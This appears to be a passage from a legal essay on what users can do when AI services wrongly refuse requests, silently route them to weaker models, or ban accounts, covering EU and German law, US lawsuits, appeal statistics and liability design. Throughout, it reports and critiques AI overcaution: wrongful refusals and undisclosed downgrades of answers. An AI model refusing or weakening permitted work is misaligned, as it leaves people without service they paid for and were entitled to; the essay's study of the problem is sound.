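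The designation may still help refused users indirectly. If OpenAI found that ChatGPT search often refused lawful questions about abortion, for example, it would have to consider a remedy, and the Commission could act if OpenAI did nothing. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that approved researchers will be able to request data for studying systemic risks. Refusal records would let them check refusal rates for which outsiders now have to rely on the companies. But OpenAI must also assess risks from illegal content and harm to public health, which give it reasons to refuse more.

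It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* points out that the Commission based the designation on user numbers for search but named ChatGPT without qualification. The Next Web, relying on Politico's reporting, says that a question about who is standing in a local election should be covered, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not be. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

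Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, partly because ChatGPT itself determines when to search the web. According to a figure they cite, it does so for 46% of queries. This creates a problem for a refused user, because if a filter stops a question immediately, nobody may be able to tell whether ChatGPT would have searched for the answer.

### What the contract allows

Everyone with an account has a contract with the provider, and a claim under that contract doesn't depend on whether the chatbot is a host, a platform or a search engine. Consumers in the EU can usually rely on the mandatory consumer law of their home country, even if the terms choose a different governing law.

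In Germany, court review of standard terms would probably help banned users more than refused ones. Courts can strike out clauses that unreasonably disadvantage users, but if a clause only describes the main service, they can generally review it only for clarity. A term excluding help with virology looks like such a description. A term allowing the company to refuse any request for any reason looks more like permission not to perform the contract, so a court could review whether it is fair. This gives companies a reason to write precise exclusions, which also help users, who can read them before they pay.

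The Federal Court of Justice's Facebook rulings would entitle the translator to a reason and a hearing before the ban, if courts extended them to AI services. Whether courts would do so is uncertain, because the rulings relied on Facebook's dominance and its importance for taking part in social life. A person banned by one AI company can often open an account with a rival the same day, and asking a chatbot a private question is less obviously public speech. On the other hand, the German constitution protects people's right to inform themselves from generally accessible sources, and the stadium ban decision required a football club to give a hearing even though a club is not a medium of public debate.

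Even if the user has no right to a hearing, a company generally needs an important reason to close a paid account immediately, as the Munich court held in the Facebook user's case. If the company has none, the translator can demand the account back and a refund for the time without it. The translator may also have the competition law claim if their business depends on that one service and they can't realistically switch.

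Restoration is less useful to the student. An order to answer one question about a toxin would come long after the exam. A general order to stop refusing harmless questions would probably be too vague, like the general ban on blocks that the Munich court rejected.

### Getting the service that was promised

The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and digital services (2019/770) suits AI services better than the DSA does. A digital service must have the quality and features that the contract describes and be as good as consumers can reasonably expect from a service of its kind, given the provider's advertising. A provider can offer less than consumers would expect only if it specifically tells them what is missing and they expressly and separately accept this when they sign up. A consumer who gets less can demand a correction. If that fails, the consumer can demand a lower price or, unless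 the defect is minor, end the contract. The directive also covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money.

The clearest breach is a secret fallback to a different model. A programmer who buys access to one model and unknowingly gets another has not received what the contract describes. Anthropic's secret weakening of some Fable 5 answers at launch raises the same problem, because a paragraph in a long safety document is not specific notice, let alone separate acceptance by the customer. But the directive protects only consumers. Most people who build advanced AI do so for work and would have to rely on ordinary contract law.

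A switch to another model is harder to challenge if the provider announced it in advance. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists the subjects that can send a Fable user's request to an Opus model, and advises against using Fable for professional biology research. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. Nobody has to read a help page before paying, so it doesn't show that the user separately accepted these limits, but it can affect what a consumer may reasonably expect.

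A consumer might still have a claim if fallback restricts access to Fable much more than the page suggests. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. The flagged request stays in the conversation and may trigger another fallback when the user returns to Fable. One misread question can therefore leave the user without the better model for a whole afternoon, unless they edit the question or start a new conversation. Requests that look like attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback.

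The student has the weakest case here too. No provider promises to answer everything, and an occasional wrongful refusal is probably within what consumers can expect. The case would be stronger if a study assistant was advertised to nurses but refused most questions about poisons.

The directive also restricts changes during the contract. A provider that makes its service worse needs a valid reason given in the contract and has to inform its customers. If the change is more than minor, customers can usually end the contract free of charge within 30 days. The stricter cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July 2026 could be such a change for a hobby programmer who subscribed in June.

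Even a good claim is usually worth little. Suppose a subscription costs €100 a month, 5% of a user's requests go to a weaker model, and that model's answers are worth 20% less. The price reduction is then 1%, or €1 a month. An amateur biologist with 60% of requests sent to the weaker model could claim €12 a month. Danny Mekić sued X over $1.87, but few people would do the same. EU law allows a consumer association to bring one claim for many subscribers.

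### Paying for a blocked request

Anthropic's charges for some blocked requests may be easier to challenge than the blocks themselves. If a classifier on the Fable models blocks a request before any answer appears, the customer pays only if the subject is biology, the development of advanced AI, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the request and the part already written.

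Anthropic says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. This limits how many people are charged because of a false positive, but most of those who pay could still be innocent because harmful requests are so rare.

German case law on bank charges could help a customer who is charged for a refused request. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice struck down processing fees for consumer loans because a bank checks a borrower's credit mainly in its own interest, and in 2017 it extended this to business loans. A customer could argue that Anthropic likewise screens requests to protect itself and the public, so a customer who gets no answer should not pay for the screening. Anthropic could reply that it charges for processing the request, which costs money whatever the outcome, and that not charging for refusals would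 let attackers test its filters for free. These reasons are stronger for charging someone who attacks the system than for charging a pharmacist with a legitimate question. A fair compromise would be to refund the charge when a review finds that the block was wrong.

### The first subscribers' lawsuits

American subscribers have begun to sue AI companies for delivering less than they advertised. In *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), Karl Kahn of Washington, D.C., is suing over Anthropic's Max 5x and Max 20x plans, which the company advertises as offering five and 20 times the usage of its Pro plan. Kahn upgraded to Max 5x in January 2026 and to Max 20x in April. The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage* reports that the plans cost $100 and $200 a month and that Kahn wants refunds for subscribers in general.

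Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes a second lawsuit, which Isabelo Pascual filed in California. Pascual says Anthropic charged full price in spring 2026 even though subscribers reached their usage limits sooner at peak hours and technical problems had weakened the reasoning of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic had acknowledged the problems with Claude Code.

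A lawsuit against the AI search company Perplexity comes closest to the programmer's complaint. According to Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026), the plaintiff alleges that Perplexity sent subscribers' queries to less capable models without adequately telling them, and that it cut back its Deep Research feature for people on the $20 Pro plan.

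These are allegations, and none of the three lawsuits appears to concern a safety filter. But a subscriber who was wrongly refused or downgraded could make the same kind of argument, based on what the company promised. A court that required a company to disclose a switch to a cheaper model would probably also require it to disclose a switch to a safer one, although safety is a better reason for switching. Section 230, which defeated Meghan Murphy's claim against Twitter, is also a weaker defence when the missing answer would have come from the company's own model rather than another person.

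English-language searches turn up no lawsuit over a wrongful ban from an AI service. They could easily miss a small claim or a judgment in another language. The lack of cases may also reflect how little a banned user usually stands to win.

### Refusals that follow a protected trait

Discrimination law applies if a service treats people worse because of a trait such as ethnic origin, sex or religion. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act covers standard contracts that a company offers to large numbers of people, and most chatbots are offered under such contracts. If a claimant proves facts that suggest discrimination, the company must show there was none. A court can order the company to stop discriminating and pay compensation.

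Discrimination is difficult to claim because filters usually react to the subject of a request. If a model refuses to discuss a religious custom, it refuses everyone who asks, although members of that religion will ask more often. German law can treat this as *indirect discrimination*, in which a neutral rule particularly disadvantages one group. A company can defend such a rule if it has a legitimate aim, such as preventing violence, and uses proportionate means. The company would find it harder to justify allowing a question in German but blocking the same question in French, as happened with some models in the study of legal prompts by Kucherenko and colleagues. Language is not itself a protected trait in German law, so a claimant would also have to connect it to ethnic origin.

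American law is less helpful against filters that nobody designed to discriminate. A federal statute of 1866 forbids race discrimination in contracts, but the claimant must show that the company would have acted differently if not for their race. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act covers more traits and provides at least $4,000 for each violation, which would make even one refusal worth suing over, but it generally requires intentional discrimination unless the claim concerns disability.

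Evidence may be easier to get than in other discrimination cases, such as those against landlords, because a tester can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times under each of two names. If it refuses 60 times under one name and 30 under the other, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten attempts under each name would be too few to detect a difference that small. This kind of test also misses differences that come from a real user's history, such as stored memories or earlier flags on the account.

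### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some AI-assisted decisions, but it rarely covers users refused by an AI service. A person can demand an explanation only if an organisation used a *high-risk* AI system to reach a decision that has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree, and they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

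The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, school admissions, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but not general-purpose chatbots or the filters that protect them. The nursing student therefore can't ask for an explanation, but a jobseeker whom an employer rejects with the help of a screening system can ask the employer for one, even if the system contains a chatbot's model. Article 86 provides only an explanation, so the jobseeker would need another law to have the decision changed.

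### Appeals to the company

For most people, the company's own appeal is the only practical remedy. According to Anthropic's help page, a banned Claude user has to log in with the banned account to find the appeal form. Most banned users can export their data from the same screen without winning the appeal, although the reason for the ban may limit what they can take. A member of an organisation that Anthropic has paused for unusual activity can request a separate review. Anthropic warns that replies currently take longer than normal.

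Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025 put the 42,000 successful appeals of early 2026 in context:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |

Bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, while successful appeals grew about 25-fold. At the old success rate, only about 13,000 people would have got their accounts back in early 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully, or corrected a few errors that each affected many accounts. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, whereas it might have risen if mistakes had become much more common. This slightly favours more careful reviews as the explanation, although a wave of throwaway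 accounts, whose owners rarely appeal, could hide a rise in mistakes.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has figures for government data requests and child safety reports, but no totals for bans or appeals.

OpenAI closed the incident over its mistaken mass suspension of 5 June 2026 almost 17 hours after it began, though Pulsetic's listing gives two hours and 42 minutes. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's updates. OpenAI marked the incident as resolved that afternoon, returned to it three hours later to deal with subscriptions and credits, then found more affected users and closed it the next morning. It restored the accounts itself and emailed the people affected, so they didn't have to prove anything. It did not publish the number of people affected.

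People whose bans OpenAI did not link to the incident had a harder time getting their accounts back. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026), a user complains on OpenAI's forum that everyone who waited got their account back, while the user's own early appeal ended in a final rejection. An OpenAI employee replied that this account had been banned a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed the case by hand. Outsiders can't tell who was right. The employee also confirmed that support staff cannot reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review. If OpenAI later discovers that a group of bans was wrong, such a rule could leave people who appealed early worse off than those who waited.

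In *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident* (2026), Haruhi968 describes losing a $200-a-month account needed for a research paper. The user says OpenAI rejected the first appeal after five days and the second within seconds, and that an AI agent closed the support case as a duplicate. The user blamed a known error of 25 June, but OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) shows that this error concerned cancelled subscriptions, and the message about suspended accounts that the user quotes comes from 5 June. The ban may therefore have had another cause, perhaps a valid one.

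The speed of the second rejection matters whatever the cause. If Article 20 of the DSA covers the ban, OpenAI must not decide a complaint by automated means alone, and a person can hardly review an account in a few seconds. OpenAI could answer that it had already reviewed the case and that the Act does not require a second review. The user could also invoke the EU's rules on automated decisions, which don't depend on whether ChatGPT is a platform, but would have to show that losing the account had serious consequences, as a researcher with a paper due might be able to do.

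Even a user in the EU whom Article 21 covers may not be able to get outside review. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, handles disputes about six social media services but no AI services.

### Verified access

AI companies also offer some users *verified-access programmes*, in which people show who they are or what they do and the company then blocks fewer of their requests. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes one for people who do cybersecurity work. Individuals can verify their identity online, companies can ask for access for a whole team, and researchers who need the most permissive models can apply to an invitation-only programme. OpenAI says it wants very few users to need any of these options. Anthropic has a similar programme for defensive security work on its Opus models.

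Some people restricted because of false alarms can lift the restriction by verifying their identity. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how repeated flags can lead OpenAI to send all of an account's requests to a weaker model until the user verifies their identity or the measure expires. This is closer to a partial ban than to a refusal, and it would be easier to classify as a suspension of part of the service under the DSA. Users did not always know that their requests were being rerouted. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and passed on OpenAI's promise to add notices, which it later did.

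Verification is a sensible way to distinguish between two people who ask the same question, because it can reduce wrongful refusals without giving the same help to anonymous attackers. But it also leaves users to resolve the company's doubts about them. A penetration tester with a passport and an employer can get through quickly, while a self-taught teenager or a journalist who needs to stay anonymous may not. The nursing student cannot use verification if the biology programmes admit only established professionals.

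OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* explains that users can also lose individual approval if they turn off extra account security or no longer have a suitable hardware key. Fixing the problem does not automatically restore approval, and a new application may fail. Users keep their ChatGPT account and chats. Someone who paid for a plan because of the verified access might have a contract claim if OpenAI withdrew that access without a reason. But a person whom OpenAI never approved would struggle to find a law that requires approval.

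### The claims side by side

The table assumes that the user is a consumer in Germany and broke no rules. The entries are predictions, because none of these claims appears to have led to a judgment against an AI service.

| Basis | Refused answer | Weaker model | Banned account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Probably nothing if the model refused; a weak argument for reasons if a classifier did | Probably nothing for one request; perhaps reasons if the whole account is downgraded | Reasons from a host; also an appeal and outside review from a platform |
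| Review of standard terms | Possible against a clause that allows any refusal | Possible against a clause that allows any substitution | Account restored if there was no good reason; perhaps a prior hearing |
| EU rules on digital services | Only if the service as a whole falls short | Strong if secret, weaker if announced | Access restored or money back |
| Discrimination law | Possible if refusals follow a protected trait | Same | Same |
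| Rules on automated decisions | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Human review if the consequences are serious |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Nothing, outside high-risk uses | Nothing, outside high-risk uses | Nothing, outside high-risk uses |
| The company's own procedure | Feedback, sometimes verified access | Feedback, sometimes verified access | Appeal form |

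## Whether AI companies should answer for wrongful refusals as platforms do

An AI company that wrongly refuses a request will seldom owe the user more than a small refund. But if its system gives a harmful answer, the company may have to pay damages for a death, and prosecutors may investigate it. Holding companies accountable for wrongful refusals would reduce this imbalance, though some remedies designed for social media do not suit a service that writes its own answers.

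### Lawsuits over harmful answers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and celebrities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the chatbots' words were protected speech and that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service.

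In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed the case to continue. It distinguished the ideas in the conversations, which product liability law does not cover, from the app's design, which it does. Garcia's complaints about the design included the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026 (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*), so no higher court reviewed the decision.

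In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI over the death of Tiru Chabba in a shooting at Florida State University, which the alleged gunman had discussed with ChatGPT. Joshi argues that ChatGPT should have refused to take part in those conversations and alerted a person. She also accuses OpenAI of *negligent entrustment*, which means giving something dangerous to a person unfit to use it, because the company could have suspended the man's account. If this argument succeeds, a company could be liable for a death if it fails to ban a dangerous user, but it will usually lose little by banning a harmless one. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and opened a criminal investigation. None of these allegations has led to a judgment.

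Proposed laws would add to the pressure on companies to refuse. The AI LEAD Act, which two US senators introduced in September 2025, would make developers liable for harm that results from careless design or inadequate warnings. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law for state legislatures, goes further. It would make a company liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the company took all reasonable care, which gives the company a strong reason to refuse anything risky. Someone who gets hurt because a chatbot withheld first-aid instructions might be able to use the bill too, but it offers little to a student who only loses an afternoon because of a refusal.

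American law, however, may reward companies for intervening less in a model's answers. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) points out that the more a company shapes those answers according to its own preferences, the less likely it is to keep its immunity under Section 230. But it is doubtful that the immunity covers chatbots at all, so a cautious company would not rely on it.

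### Pressure from customers

Even without legal liability, a company that refuses too much can lose customers. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic, once aware of the problem, worked promptly with the government and its partners to solve it. Criticism also led Anthropic to make Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible.

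A single toxicologist has much less influence. Suppose a company has ten million subscribers who each pay €20 a month, and one in 1,000 does work that the filter often blocks. If all 10,000 of them leave, the company loses €2.4 million a year, or 0.1% of its subscription income. One lawsuit over a death could cost more than that.

Customers also can't react to an answer that was secretly weakened, and switching companies doesn't help if the leading ones all block the same subject. Market pressure therefore works well against mistakes that many customers notice but poorly against those that affect a small profession.

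### Where the platform analogy holds

The German courts gave Facebook's users procedural rights partly because leaving Facebook is hard. Someone who switches chatbots may lose saved conversations or a tool their employer chose, but they don't lose an audience. Users' dependence on a chatbot is therefore a weak argument for a right to any particular answer, though a better one for protection against wrongful bans, especially for people whose work is stored in the account.

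The lack of explanations is at least as serious for AI users as for social media users. A user whose request is refused may not know whether a classifier misread a word, the model was too cautious or the company prohibits the subject. This makes it hard to decide whether to rephrase the question, appeal or change provider.

Companies can object that giving reasons for refusals also helps people who want to get round a filter. This is a bigger problem for AI than for social media, because an attacker can send a chatbot thousands of versions of a question and learn from each reply. The danger depends on how detailed the reasons are. Telling someone that a request triggered the rule on toxins reveals little compared with giving the classifier's exact score. Anthropic already tells developers the category when a classifier stops an answer, so it evidently considers the category safe to disclose.

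Refusals also affect some groups more than others. Biology filters mostly affect biologists, and in the study of legal prompts, one model was much less helpful to a supposed court employee in French than in German. These differences are a reason to measure errors separately for each subject and language, though they don't make every such refusal wrong, since a virology filter can't work without affecting virologists.

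Another argument for accountability is the right to receive information. Aswad (2026) argues in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* that the international standard on free expression protects people's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI output, and that companies offering general-purpose AI should respect this right. The standard limits what governments may restrict, but companies have only a responsibility to respect it, which a refused user usually can't enforce in court.

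Platforms remove posts partly to protect other people who might come across them. AI companies mostly lack this reason to refuse requests because, as Jotup's *AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* points out, users of generative AI will rarely see hate speech or misinformation unless they look for it. That weakens the case for refusing to answer a controversial political question, but not the case for refusing to help someone make a poison, because the victim would be somebody else.

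The analogy to platforms is weakest for the remedy, because a refused user wants something new rather than their own work back. The difference is smaller when the user supplies the material, as when a novelist asks for help editing a murder scene and the refusal makes it harder to finish the manuscript. It disappears when a company bans an account, because the user wants that account back.

AI users can also reword a refused request and try again, which helps much less when a platform has removed a post. Rewording often works if the system misunderstood a word, but not if the filter covers a whole subject. It can also count against the user, because someone who sends five versions of a blocked question looks like an attacker testing the filter.

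The most serious objection to accountability is that one harmful answer can do more harm than a great many wrongful refusals. Suppose a stricter biology filter wrongly blocks an extra million requests a year, costing users €5 each, or €5 million in total. If the filter protects against a disaster that would cost €100 billion, it only has to reduce the yearly chance of that disaster by more than one in 20,000 to be worth having. Now suppose a filter on violence in crime fiction wrongly blocks as many requests at the same total cost, and a bad answer might lead to a complaint that costs €1,000 to settle. That filter would have to prevent 5,000 complaints a year to be worthwhile. The objection is a good reason to let companies keep wide safety margins for a few subjects, but not to exempt all their refusals from scrutiny.

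### Whether a duty to answer compels speech

In the United States, AI companies would argue that the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring their chatbots to answer. *Moody v. NetChoice* protects a platform's choices about other people's posts, and a chatbot's answer seems closer to the company's own words. But the argument works only if the chatbot's answers count as speech and the rights at stake are the company's.

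Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, give three reasons for protecting AI output against government restrictions. The first is the company's own right to speak. A company shapes what its model writes by choosing the training data and using human feedback, much as a publisher shapes a newspaper by hiring reporters. Volokh and colleagues consider this a hard question, because nobody at the company has written the answers or even seen most of them.

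Volokh and colleagues give more weight to the rights of users. People have a right to receive ideas even from a source that has no free speech rights, such as a foreign government or a dead author. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad. People also use AI to produce their own writing, and Volokh and colleagues compare it to a camera, which the First Amendment protects as a means of gathering material for later speech.

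A company that refuses to answer can rely only on its own speech right. Users' rights protect people who want AI output from a government that wants to suppress it, and a law requiring an answer would give those users what they asked for. The compelled speech objection therefore relies mainly on the company's right, which is the justification Volokh and colleagues find most difficult. A company could still make a good case for its deliberate refusals. Its developers may not foresee an ordinary answer, but when a model declines to discuss weapons, it applies a policy that people wrote and trained it to follow.

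This argument is much weaker for wrongful refusals, since by definition the company's own rules allow the request. When a filter wrongly flags a nursing question as a poisoning plan, the company is not expressing an opinion about nursing, and correcting the error does not force it to convey a message it rejects. But the error is difficult to prove, because the company could claim that its rules did prohibit the request, and a court would then have to decide what those rules mean.

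The judge in *Garcia* was "not prepared to hold" that Character Technologies' chatbot output was speech "at this stage". She allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech, as the Supreme Court had once allowed a beer seller to rely on the rights of young men who wanted to buy beer. But the company still had to show that the output was speech. It compared its chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what made them similar. The judge also drew on Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about whether a language model's decisions express a human's choice.

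Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) highlights the words "at this stage" in the court's statement that it was not prepared to hold that Character AI's output is speech. The question was still open when the case settled. FIRE, a free speech organisation, argued in a brief that the court had failed to appreciate what its decision meant for free speech.

Scholars also disagree about whether AI output is protected speech. Salib (2024), in *AI outputs are not protected speech*, warns that protecting it could have dire consequences for safety legislation. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that a chatbot's answer does not become speech when someone reads it, just as the crash of a falling tree does not become speech when someone hears it. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, takes the middle position that although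 AI itself is not human, restrictions on it can raise serious First Amendment issues if they affect human speakers or listeners.

If courts decide that AI output is the company's protected speech, companies will have a better defence against both duties to answer and many claims over harmful answers, and they will lose both defences if courts decide that it isn't speech. The First Amendment therefore gives legislators no clear reason to penalise only harmful answers. Duties to explain refusals or publish statistics are easier to defend than duties to answer, and Volokh and colleagues accept that some disclosure requirements for AI may be constitutional. A free-speech objection would probably not decide the matter in Germany, where the Facebook rulings balanced the company's rights against its users' rights.

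### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government with power over refusals might use it to attack limits it dislikes. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War illustrates this risk. However, the dispute did not concern wrongful refusals as defined here, because Anthropic's rules expressly excluded the uses in question.

Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Department of War used Claude. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or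 perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth prohibited military contractors from doing any business with the company. A formal designation followed in March.

On 27 August the California court ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. It emphasised that the department could choose any AI supplier it liked. The court protected Anthropic's speech in a public debate, so the ruling does not give companies a constitutional right to refuse particular uses. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

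The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached a different result on 25 September in a separate challenge, voting two to one to uphold an exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree.

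Supporters of the government's position are reasonably concerned that a company creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of AI that is critical to a mission (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). But this is mainly a reason to choose another supplier, and it does not explain why a contractor that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

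A law on wrongful refusals can reduce this danger by holding companies to their own published rules and leaving enforcement to courts or independent reviewers. Officials would then have no power to decide which questions an AI system must answer. However, the law would not help users who object to a rule itself.

### Five designs

Legislators could choose among five main ways of making AI companies answer for wrongful refusals, or combine several of them.

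| Design | Works well for | Works badly for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and reasons | Classifier blocks, fallbacks and bans | Refusals by the model itself, whose cause may be unclear |
| Published error rates | Small errors that affect many people | Someone who needs an answer now |
| Human review | Bans and lasting downgrades | Single refused questions |
| Outside review | Bans that the company won't lift, and disputes about a whole filter | Anything urgent |
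| Damages | Provable financial losses | Refusals that cause mere inconvenience |

Companies could easily give notice and reasons for classifier blocks and fallbacks, because the system already records which classifier was triggered. A model can also explain its own refusal, but its explanation may not give the real cause. The main drawback of giving reasons is that they help attackers, though a company can limit this by naming only the category. At a minimum, the law should require companies to tell users when they weaken an answer.

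To publish error rates, a company could have people review a random sample of blocked requests. If they found that 900 out of 1,000 blocks were wrong, the true share would very probably be within about two percentage points of 90%. Refusals by the model itself are harder to count because the company first has to find them among ordinary answers. Reviewers would also have to read private conversations, so the company would need to remove names and other identifying details.

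The model bill by Winters and colleagues would make companies publish information about their chatbots every month, and a legislature could add wrongful refusals to what they must report. A company could lower its reported rate of wrongful refusals by prohibiting more in its rules, so it should also have to publish how often it refuses requests on each subject, rightly or wrongly.

Human review of every contested refusal would be expensive. Suppose a service blocks ten million requests a day and users contest one in 1,000. At five minutes each, the 10,000 reviews would require more than 100 full-time reviewers. Most users who contested a refusal would have given up or found the answer elsewhere by the time a reviewer replied.

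Bans differ from refusals because they are rarer and do more damage. Reviewing the 398,000 appeals Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would have taken about 220 people, at half an hour per appeal. AI companies have little justification for owing banned users less than platforms do.

Outside review costs more per case and takes longer. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, which would be acceptable for a closed account but too long for an urgent question. Reviewers could do more for refused users by examining a filter as a whole. For example, an association of toxicologists could submit 200 blocked questions, and the reviewers could check how many the company's rules allow. This kind of review suits AI because anyone can ask the same questions again after the company changes the filter. The company would have to pay for the review and might have to show the reviewers confidential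 details of its safeguards.

Damages are a suitable remedy for people who can prove a loss, such as a translator who misses a deadline because of a wrongful ban, or a company that can show how much it lost because an AI system secretly gave it weakened answers. A fixed payment for each wrongful refusal would be much harder to justify. If a service wrongly refused one in 10,000 of a billion daily requests and owed €50 each time, it would have to pay €5 million a day, mostly to people who had lost a minute or two.

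## How liability for both kinds of error would change safety training

A company that owed €50 for every wrongful refusal would refuse fewer requests, but it might then help with too many harmful ones. Some algebra shows how its costs for the two kinds of error should relate, but it is harder to predict how the company would change its models. It could accept more harmful answers, build a system that makes fewer errors of both kinds, or disguise its refusals so that nobody counts them.

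### The refusal threshold

Let *p* be the chance that a request is harmful, *H* the harm if the system helps with a harmful request, and *B* the loss if it refuses a harmless one. Helping costs *pH* on average, and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Refusing is therefore right when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If a wrongful refusal costs €1 and a harmful answer costs €99, the system should refuse any request that is more than 1% likely to be harmful. It should therefore refuse a request that is 98% likely to be harmless, because helping would cost €1.98 on average and refusing only €0.98. Even a system with the ideal threshold makes many wrongful refusals, so a single one does not show that the company did anything wrong.

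A company cares only about the costs that reach it. If it bears a share *a* of the harm and a share *b* of the loss from refusals, it will refuse when

*p* > *bB* / (*bB* + *aH*)

| What the company pays | Its threshold |
|---|---|
| All of both costs | 1% |
| All of the harm, a tenth of the loss from refusals | About 0.1% |
| 30% of both costs | 1% |
| A tenth of the harm, all of the loss from refusals | About 9% |
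| The same fine for either error | 50% |

In the second row, the company refuses a request with a 0.5% chance of being harmful, although refusing costs about €1 on average and helping only about 50 cents. Under equal fines, it helps with a request that is 40% likely to be harmful, at an average cost to the victims of almost €40. A legislator who wants to treat both errors alike should therefore choose *symmetric error accountability* over equal fines. Under this rule, a company bears the same share of the harm from wrongful refusals as from harmful answers.

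The threshold depends only on the ratio between the shares of the two kinds of loss that the company bears, but the size of those shares affects how much it will spend on improving its system. Suppose a better filter costs €3 million and would prevent €10 million in losses to users and victims. A company that bears all of those losses will build it, but one that bears a tenth of each kind would save only €1 million, so it will keep the old filter even though its threshold is right.

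Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for an AI company, so the formula cannot show whether companies now refuse too much. Some people harmed by an answer never sue, which lowers *a*, and losing customers over refusals raises *b* even without legal liability. If *b* were zero, a company would refuse every request that carried any risk. Germany's Network Enforcement Act allowed fines only for removing too little, yet social networks left up most reported posts, possibly because they had commercial reasons to keep them.

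### A laboratory test

No AI company has yet faced liability for both kinds of error, so the closest evidence comes from the laboratory game that inspired the EU's outside review of platform decisions. In *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022), 148 students played in pairs. One student played the platform and had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, which stood for deciding whether a post was illegal. Wrongly keeping a post could cost this player all their earnings from that set of rounds, while wrongly removing one cost almost nothing. In some sessions, the other player could appeal a decision to an outside body, which was always right, and the platform paid if it lost.

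| | Without outside review | With outside review |
|---|---|---|
| First decision wrongly removed a post | 30% | 19% |
| First decision wrongly kept a post | 12% | 18% |
| Final outcome correct | 58% | 75% |

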